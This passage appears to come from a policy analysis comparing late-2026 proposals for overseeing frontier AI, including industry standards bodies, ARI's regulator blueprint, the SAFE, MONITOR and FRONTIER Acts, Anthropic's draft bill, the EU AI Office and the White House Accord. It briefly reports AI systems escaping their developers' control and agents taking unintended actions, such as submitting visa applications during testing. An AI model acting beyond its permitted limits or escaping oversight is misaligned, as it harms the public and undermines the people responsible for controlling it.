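Three other plans for a body modelled on FINRA appeared in the summer of 2026. Google proposed one called "FARO" in a June policy paper. Hassabis's essay followed in July, and three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Thomas complained that the proposals left open who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that disputed or ignored a decision. The table compares them with his own proposal.

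| | Thomas | Hassabis | Google's FARO | Treasury proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Industry body; the agency approves them and can substitute its own | Industry-funded standards body | Industry body on the FINRA pattern | Independent regulator on the FINRA pattern |
| Who checks | Industry body's enforcement staff | The standards body would test models; wider checks left open | Left open | Left open |
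| Who punishes | Industry body for lesser breaches; the agency for major ones | Left open, except that models would eventually have to pass to enter the US market | Left open | Left open |
| Who supervises | Commerce Department agency built around CAISI | Federal government | Federal government | SEC |

The clearest difference between the plans is the Treasury's choice of the SEC as supervisor. No agency has more experience overseeing SROs, but Thomas objects that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The plans also differ on who should sit on the board. Hassabis imagines including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, while Thomas would prefer people who are good at challenging executives, since the technical staff would design the tests.

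Google and Hassabis both want the rules to cover foreign models. In its paper, Google supports a long-term arrangement in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals. That would spare developers repeated tests, but each government would have to trust the others not to favour their own companies.

Hassabis wanted the industry body he proposed to be running before the end of 2026. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), he stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. He has said he will spend more time on policy. His essay's largest practical effect was on the companies.

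### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing a joint standards body after Hassabis published his essay. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. No established news outlet had reported a launch by 4 December, so the Authority was probably still a plan.

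The companies had first wanted a federal supervisor. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea, and the order stalled. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action. This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, as retold in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

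Under the plan, the Authority would certify auditors, support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for all the testing that frontier models need, but they had not agreed how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work. Candidates for senior posts included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as a scientific adviser, Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation nonprofit METR. The group had not yet approached all the candidates.

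Without a government supervisor, the Authority would lack most of what makes FINRA effective. No law would require developers to join or stay. The founders did not expect to include Meta and many open-model developers in the first round of evaluations, so members could bear costs that some rivals avoided, which is the problem Thomas set out to solve. No agency could replace weak rules or hear an appeal from a company that thought its competitors had judged it unfairly. The founders would also decide which models count as "frontier", a decision Thomas would not leave to the industry.

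FINRA's members can coordinate without breaking antitrust law because Congress provided for it. The Authority's members would have no such protection, which would matter most if they wanted to agree on a slower pace of releases. As a stopgap, Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor agreements between companies, to exempt a voluntary body from antitrust liability. CAISI could then approve the body's testing guidelines, and the government could buy only from developers that followed them.

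Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the founders had not said how the Authority would enforce its standards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing could become a "checkbox exercise" unless companies had to fix the faults that testers found.

The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with Trump in September names no agency to supervise them and sets no penalties, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and said they would aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials he appointed in October,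 has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it could not do for AI what the SEC does for finance.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more optimistic about voluntary promises. It raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break public commitments. The same approach might work for companies that publicly promised to follow the Authority's standards, but companies could still make the promise vague or not make it.

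### Should industry money pay for standards?

Industry would still fund the rule-making under a supervised body, which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want to prevent. They compare industry-funded evaluation to the credit-rating business before 2008, when bond issuers paid for the ratings. They also doubt that public seats on a board are a sufficient safeguard. Public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time, which may move the board away from public priorities even if the number of public seats stays the same. Critics of FINRA call this "composition drift".

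One proposed alternative is to give evaluation to institutions with a record of public-interest work. A possible pairing is RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which specializes in civil rights. Companies would commit to several years of funding and model access in a single agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

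Thomas's design answers part of this objection. A bond issuer could switch rating agencies, but a computing provider could not refuse to pay a compulsory levy or send the money to a more lenient overseer. If the statute also fixed its range, the levy would work much like a tax. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy do not identify a lasting source of neutral money for writing standards. Congress is the obvious source, but Thomas considers its annual appropriations too unstable. A compulsory levy seems a reasonable compromise, provided that those who pay it do not control how the body uses it.

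That makes the board crucial, and FINRA's board may soon change. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, reports that on 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats. The public majority dates from a 1996 enforcement order, which the SEC issued after finding that traders had too much influence over FINRA's predecessor. FINRA argues that many of the old conflicts came from owning the Nasdaq stock market, which it no longer does, and that more industry governors would bring more expertise. FINRA would keep a public majority on its audit committee, and the SEC would still supervise FINRA.

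The SEC had not announced a decision by late November. Either way, the request exposes a weakness in relying on the board to keep industry money from shaping the rules. FINRA's bylaws and an SEC order establish its public majority, and the SEC can agree to change both. Congress could make an AI body's independent majority harder to undo by writing it into the statute. It would also have to drop the industry governors' veto over independent candidates, or the members could still fill that majority with people they were comfortable with.

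## The case for a government regulator

Supporters of a government regulator would let companies advise on the rules but not vote on them. In the coalition letter of 16 September 2026, ARI and 19 other organizations asked the Senate to have the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI. The signatories range from AI safety groups, such as the Future of Life Institute, to Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life. They also want independent evaluators to examine models before companies deploy them, even internally, and states to stay free to pass stricter laws.

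Private auditors, rather than government employees, could do the testing the letter calls for, provided they applied the government's standards and developers could not refuse the audit. The signatories agree that the government should write the standards but leave open who should do most of the other jobs.

### What only the state can do

A private overseer usually sees only what a developer has agreed to show it, but a government can make refusal illegal. According to the coalition letter, AI companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report such incidents within 15 days if they fell within the bill's definition, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, Broadband Breakfast reported. Representative Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace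 government reviews, according to MeriTalk. Clearances matter most when reviewers test a model on weapons, because the facts needed to judge its answers may be secret.

The need for access may also grow. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why the most powerful models do what they do. Congress could delegate some of its power to a private body, as it did with FINRA, but the power to compel would still come from the state.

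Stopping a release also requires legal authority. A certifier can withhold its certificate and an industry body can expel a member, but a developer could ignore both unless the law forbade the release. Every design described so far therefore relies on an agency or a court to enforce a block. The government already blocks releases, and ARI complains that it does so without stating its criteria. If the government is going to block models anyway, a regulator with published rules would at least tell developers what to expect and give judges a standard for reviewing its decisions. This seems to be the strongest argument for a regulator, and it should appeal even to people who distrust the government.

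Supporters also argue that voters should have a say in how much danger the public has to accept. An agency's leaders answer to elected politicians, while a certifier answers mainly to its clients and its licensing agency. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. They read this as a mandate to act on AI, though the poll is poor evidence for any particular institution. It combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose for local reasons such as electricity use. Answering to politicians could also weaken enforcement, since Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and an agency whose head agreed with him might leave its powers unused.

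Senator Adam Schiff argued in October that companies should not set the rules for their own products because they want profits and face the competitive pressure that Thomas describes (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) adds that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and that this failed.

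The profit motive is a better reason than competitive pressure to prefer a government agency. Competitive pressure is a reason to bind every company, regardless of who writes the rules. But companies that write their own standards, alone or as a group, can weaken them when they become expensive to follow.

### How ARI's regulator would work

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes a federal regulator in detail. The regulator would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI's computing threshold is the same as Thomas's, and both would eventually replace it with a test of capabilities. The rules would also apply to models that a company uses only internally, because a model can become dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to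 it.

Each developer would write and publish its own safety framework, but the regulator would set the minimum that every framework had to meet. A framework would have to cover five dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- hacking
- harmful manipulation, such as a foreign state's influence campaign
- loss of control over a model
- the automation of AI research

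For each danger, the developer would explain how it tests its models and why those tests are good enough. It would also state which results would make it add safeguards and when it would alert the federal authorities. A named officer would be responsible for carrying out the framework.

The regulator would then update the minimum at regular intervals, drawing on developers' published commitments, technical analysis from CAISI, independent research and its own examiners' findings. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of everyone. The level of safety could rise from one cycle to the next but never fall. ARI would allow a looser technical requirement if research showed that it protected the public equally well. To apply that test, however, the regulator would have to compare the chances of rare disasters under two rules, and nobody can yet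 do that with much precision. A needlessly strict rule might therefore be hard to remove.

Government examiners would check whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework met the federal minimum. Some would test models, and others would inspect the company's practices continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks. ARI wants both because they catch different failures. Tests can show that a model became dangerous and the company did nothing, while an inspection can show that the company never ran its own tests. Incident reports and protected whistleblowers could also trigger an examination.

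ARI sees no healthy market in IVOs today, so government staff would do all the examinations at first. It expects that the government could keep enough expertise but might not have enough people to examine every developer continuously. If enough qualified IVOs appeared for a particular danger, they could take over some of the checks on whether developers followed their frameworks. The government would keep doing some of these examinations itself, partly to be able to reproduce the IVOs' work. It would never delegate the judgement of whether a framework was adequate.

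If a danger arose that the standards did not cover, designated senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant the extension. Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before any of these activities could be halted.

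The blueprint would require every framework to include conditions for stopping development or deployment, a less conspicuous provision that could matter more in practice. If a developer and the regulator disagreed over whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI would have the developer stop until they resolved the dispute. The 72-hour limit applies only to emergency orders, so an ordinary technical disagreement could delay a model for months. ARI would need to add a deadline or a quick appeal to prevent that.

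Developers would also send the regulator confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their AI research, and would report major changes within four business days. The reports are meant to give the regulator some warning of new dangers, which could appear between updates to the standards if AI systems made research much faster. ARI limits the scheme in other ways, including by having it expire after nine years unless Congress renews it. Complying would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

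### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Members of Congress have proposed similar powers. A 2023 framework from Senator Blumenthal's office would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body, which would have licensed only companies that tested their models before deployment, managed risks and reported harmful incidents. In 2025 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would require developers to go through a federal evaluation program before putting advanced systems on the market, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

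Two stronger proposals appeared in December 2026. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two with a revised FRONTIER Act and judges SAFE the strongest. The table compares SAFE and MONITOR with ARI's blueprint.

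| | ARI's blueprint | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Frontier models, in internal use or on release | Frontier models, in internal use or on release | Advanced models, before release |
| Who sets the requirements | Federal regulator, perhaps in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Government examiners, with IVOs perhaps joining later | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | IVOs |
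| What stops a model | An unresolved dispute over a safeguard, or an emergency order | An order from the Commerce Secretary | The lack of government approval |
| Stricter state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

SAFE and MONITOR differ most in what happens when the government does nothing. MONITOR would create a licensing system, so a model would stay off the market until the government approved it, and a slow agency would delay every developer. Under SAFE, models would have to meet federal standards, but one that still looked too dangerous could be released unless the Commerce Secretary decided to block it. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act lets developers release a model if the review runs past its deadline. MONITOR's approach makes the most sense for a model that could cause irreversible harm, but only if the agency has enough staff to answer promptly.

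MONITOR also depends more on private testers than one might expect of a licensing law. The government would make the decision, but IVOs would gather the evidence for it. In September Schiff praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and said the law should require them everywhere. SAFE would place evaluators inside companies too, but they would work for the government. Officials could then see a model being built instead of relying on a report about the finished product.

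SAFE goes furthest in its powers over the pace of AI development. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Companies seem unlikely to impose a binding limit on themselves, though Hassabis suggested that an industry body might coordinate a slowdown. Holding back a whole industry would also affect so many people that elected officials are the natural ones to decide on it.

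The draft would also make developers liable for harm when their models take unintended actions against other people. This rule is nearly the opposite of Ball's safe harbour and would probably cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary considerable discretion, because the Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. That standard leaves as much to judgement as "high confidence" does in Hadfield and Clark's example. The separate emergency power is narrower. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said in a statement from her office that it would apply when a model posed "a serious and immediate danger".

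The emergency power would also take effect long before most of the draft's other measures, which would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. In the meantime, the Secretary could halt models before the standards and government evaluators meant to guide such decisions were in place. The result might closely resemble the unexplained interventions that ARI wants a regulator to replace.

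The sponsors of SAFE promise due process for developers. Unless Congress provided another route, a developer could usually challenge a final decision under either bill in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. A judge would ask whether the agency had followed the law and given good reasons, but would not normally retest the model. Such cases often take months or years, so by the time a developer won, its model could have lost most of its commercial value. ARI's blueprint provides fast court review, which suits AI better, but only for emergency orders.

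Neither bill would override stricter state laws, which is a recent change. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in mid-September on a draft that would have let Washington block unsafe models but overridden state AI laws. Two days later, the coalition letter warned the Senate against that kind of exchange. A federal minimum protects people in states that want more safety, but developers could still face different rules across the country.

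Neither bill is close to passing. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of SAFE, and MONITOR has no Republican support. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever they pass.

### Federal charters

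Representative Jayapal's charter framework goes furthest toward government control. Her proposed authority would test high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and approve them before release. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, and their executives would have to certify the company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. The plan also covers much more than safety. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both, and its board would need a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist. Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework does not define an "AI company", so it is unclear who would need a charter.

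Jayapal is as concerned about the economic power of AI companies as about the danger of their models. Someone who wants strict safety tests has no particular reason to support the rest of her plan, and bundling the tests with it would probably make them harder to pass into law.

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union already has a regulator for general-purpose AI models. Its AI Act gives this job to the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

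The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses such risk, a threshold ten times lower than ARI's. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also secure the model against hackers and report serious incidents.

The AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these do not show whether the developer has complied, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's interface or to its source code. The Commission can then tell the developer to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the company's annual worldwide revenue or €15 million,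 whichever is higher. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

These are most of the powers that American supporters of a regulator want, but the Act does not require the Commission's approval before release. It also does not cover most models that a company uses only internally. If the breaches of summer 2026 had happened in Europe during tests of unreleased models, the AI Office might have had less authority over them than SAFE would give the Commerce Department.

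The Act states its duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting developers, researchers and civil society groups. Its safety chapter commits a developer to set out in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable and to report to the AI Office on each model it releases. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to find another way to show the Commission that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

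The code gives developers a reason to follow detailed safety practices without making them law. Signatories still propose their own limits on acceptable risk, as they would under ARI's blueprint. The main difference is that ARI's regulator would also set a binding minimum for those limits and raise it over time.

### Would officials write the wrong rules, or write them too late?

The main objection to a government regulator is that officials know less about AI than developers do and take longer to act. Their rules could be wrong from the start or soon out of date. Hadfield and Clark's "technical deficit" is one version of this objection. The history of the AI Act partly supports it. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 with no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations, and the Commission had no power to enforce them until more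 than five years after its proposal.

Supporters reply that a law can set the goals and let an agency revise the technical details. Europe's code can change without a new Act, and ARI's regulator would update its minimum standards regularly. Developers would share their knowledge but would not set the standards. If a danger appeared between updates, the agency could use its emergency power.

The reply addresses late rules better than wrong ones. An agency can replace an outdated test much faster than a legislature can amend a law, although American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments first. But officials who depend on developers for technical advice may not notice when that advice favours a weak test. To address this, ARI proposes government examiners who test models themselves and learn from several companies at once. The regulator would have special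 hiring and pay powers to recruit them, perhaps through a national laboratory.

Flexible rules also weaken the argument about voters, because a vague statute leaves officials to decide how much risk the public should bear. Congress could avoid much of this by naming the harms it wants to prevent and the level of risk it will accept, then leaving the agency to choose and update the tests, but it has been reluctant to do so. Anthropic's draft bill sets numerical thresholds for casualties and losses, which makes it more specific on this point than most proposals from people who want a stronger regulator.

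## The case for outside auditors who report to an agency

A government can decide whether a model is safe enough without employing everyone who tests it. In several American proposals, private auditors examine the developer and report their findings to a public body, which decides how to respond.

This differs from certification, where a private body's decision itself has legal effect. Under Ball's plan, for example, a certificate would have protected the developer from some lawsuits. An auditor's approval gives no such protection, so if the auditor was too lenient, officials can still act against the developer and injured people can still sue. But an auditor's criticism has no automatic effect either, so a developer with a damning report can keep selling its model until an official or judge intervenes.

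Supporters argue that the auditors supply technical staff whom the agency would struggle to hire, while officials who answer to voters still decide how much danger the public should accept. The idea also has unusually broad backing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both the large developers and the safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party auditing. Some of that support may be shallow, since a developer risks little by accepting an audit that cannot stop a release.

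### "Trust but verify" in California and Illinois

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, responds to a problem that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, calls an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence in the meantime. It relies on developers, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives government bodies the means to check their claims.

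The Carnegie writers are close to the law and the industry. One has since joined Anthropic and another works for the California Office of Emergency Services, while Ball, who sat on the report's advisory group, is now at OpenAI. But they do not treat SB 53 as sufficient. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

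So far California has relied more on trusting developers than on checking what they say. It does not require outside audits, and SB 813 only creates a list of approved organizations that a developer may hire. The break-ins that Anthropic discovered months late show why outside checks matter, because until then even a completely honest report from the company would have been wrong.

Illinois's SB 315, which was inspired by California's SB 53, goes further by adding annual independent compliance audits starting in 2028. Outside auditors will then do some of the checking that California leaves to officials. But where developers write their own safety plans, a compliance audit can miss weaknesses in the plans themselves. Suppose a company promises to test each model for its ability to help make a biological weapon. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, but the company has complied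 even if the test was too easy.

### The FRONTIER Act in July 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, addresses that problem by requiring two outside checks. An auditor checks whether a developer followed its safety framework. For the largest companies, a licensed IVO also judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The duties increase with company size, and each group in the table below also has the duties of the groups to its left.

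| | Any frontier developer | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, over the past three years | No minimum | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Main duties | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use | Give an IVO access to records, staff and systems; respond to its findings |
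| Outside check | None | Yearly audit of compliance with the framework | IVO assessment, at least every six months, of whether safeguards are adequate |

A new Under Secretary for AI Security at the Commerce Department, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the terms for licensing IVOs. Applicants for a licence would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit a testing plan. The developer would hire the compliance auditor, who would need relevant experience but no licence. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

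The IVO's question is hard because the bill counts safeguards as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An IVO assessing a model that could speed up drug discovery but also help someone make a weapon would have to weigh one against the other. Hadfield and Clark want officials to make that kind of political judgement. The Under Secretary could narrow the question by regulation, but the bill's definition gives little guidance.

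The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a bad one. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any weaknesses, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer would have to send the government its response and the IVO's opinion of it, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have to report that within a week. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an accident.

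The bill gives IVOs a good reason to be candid. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The agency would be almost the only body able to punish an IVO that was merely careless, because people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Developers would not get this protection from lawsuits.

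An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then halt the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step if the danger was too close. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review the halt only on constitutional grounds. ARI's blueprint, by contrast, would require officials to go to court after 72 hours. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

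The same section would forbid every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out the kind of informal pressure the White House put on OpenAI in early summer, if officials justified it on that ground. If the Commerce Secretary chose not to act, nobody else in the executive branch could step in on that ground either.

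The bill is weakest on dangers that are serious but not imminent. A developer could face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing an IVO access, missing a report or breaking its own framework. But the bill sets no explicit penalty for a developer that responds to the IVO on time but doesn't fix the weakness the IVO found. The Under Secretary might be able to require repairs by regulation. Fathom (2026), which endorsed the bill on the day it was introduced, asked for more ways to make companies fix such weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". That change should be a priority, because most of an auditor's useful findings will probably concern problems that are not yet emergencies.

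### Trahan's revision

By November Trahan was rewriting the bill. The July text would already have made Commerce the regulator, so the most important changes concern the states and the scope of the audits. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize, the new version would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one. It would also widen the duty to report safety incidents. Developers would face extra disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build new models with few people involved.

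The July text would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office said in September that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", Saxena reported. Illinois could therefore have lost its audits before they began. Under the revision, Illinois could keep its audits if they were at least as strict as the federal ones.

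The change could also cost the bill its Republican support. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the original, and part of that bill's appeal was a single national rulebook. Democratic sponsor Scott Peters praised its uniform standards in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Obernolte has not endorsed Trahan's changes, and she may go ahead without him. Fathom's endorsement was for the July text. A Democratic House could pass the revision next year without many Republicans, but the Senate's 60-vote requirement and Trump's veto would still be obstacles. Obernolte's version might attract more votes, but it would stop states from demanding more.

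### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft uses almost the same definition of a catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act and gives auditors the same 72 hours to report one. It builds on the company's June framework, which would cover any developer of very large models that earns more than $500 million a year from AI or budgets more than $1 billion a year for AI research. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, Baker Botts explains. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models.

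The two bills differ most on how the government could stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt it and defend the order later, while Anthropic's bill would make Commerce go to a judge first.

Anthropic had a good reason to want a judge involved, since the government had forced it to disable Fable 5 only months earlier. A judge would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked. The evaluator's report might also matter more to a judge than to an official, because the government would need evidence in court and the report would often be the best it had.

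The drawback is that a judge with no technical training would have to decide quickly whether a disaster was coming. The companies have disclosed no incident that caused anything close to $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. To stop one of the models involved in the summer's break-ins, Commerce would have had to show that something far worse was likely to happen soon. Commerce could also ignore the evaluator's report, and states would then be limited in what they could do because the draft would override some of their laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

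The draft is still private and may change. In its current form, it would protect developers well if the government acted too hastily, but would do much less to protect the public if the government failed to act.

### The White House Accord

The administration's own plan also relies on outside auditors, but they would not report to an agency. Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The companies promised four layers of control:

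- technical controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies agreed to meet and develop standards together. They also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

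The 31 December deadline for hiring those auditors came later, from a 3 December meeting between company representatives and members of Trump's Super Intelligence Force. According to a White House statement that Reuters quoted, each company would also set up its internal team by the end of December and announce how it planned to implement its internal controls. The companies committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired on the December deadline might start work a month before the company had settled the standards to audit against.

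A board committee can order a repair faster than a regulator can. But its members owe their duties to the company, and the Accord gives the public no right to learn what the auditor tells them. A director who reads that a model is dangerous could face the same commercial pressure as the executives who built it.

AI companies' record on earlier promises to the White House is not encouraging. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 companies whether they would keep the voluntary AI commitments they had made to President Biden. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. The companies had made some progress, especially on security testing, but less on public reporting. It is unclear how much of that progress they would have made without the pledge.

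The Accord may still be a first step towards a law. The Force is due to report to Trump around the beginning of February, 120 days after he created it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its head, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, said in October that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk (2026) reported that the Force is considering compulsory incident reporting. One reason is that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. As of early December, however, the Accord still did not legally require the companies to show the government an auditor's report.

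### What if the agency does not act?

Outside auditors help an agency that lacks staff much more than one whose leaders do not want to act. An agency too small to examine every developer itself could read the auditors' reports and concentrate on the worst cases. It would still need some experts of its own to spot an auditor whose tests were too easy. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this problem by letting the Under Secretary order another assessment to check the first.

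Leaders who do not want to act are a bigger problem, and a realistic one. When the White House presented the Accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, officials with that preference could delay the IVO system without missing any fixed licensing deadline. Developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take a client. If the Under Secretary licensed none, no developer would need an assessment. The yearly compliance audits would begin anyway, because they have their own start date and do not need licensed auditors.

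People outside the agency could use an IVO's findings. Customers and insurers could read the public version of its report. A person injured by the model might use a warning the developer ignored to show that it had been careless. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue a developer that obstructed an assessment, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. Developers and IVOs would have to keep the full reports for at least five years, so a later administration could reopen the matter.

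These effects are real, but most would come slowly or only after someone had been hurt. None of these people could use the Act to halt a model on the grounds that it was dangerous. If an IVO warned the Commerce Secretary that a model was about to help with an attack, the Secretary could lawfully let the developer release it the next day. The July text sets no deadline for answering such a warning and does not require the Secretary to explain a decision to do nothing.

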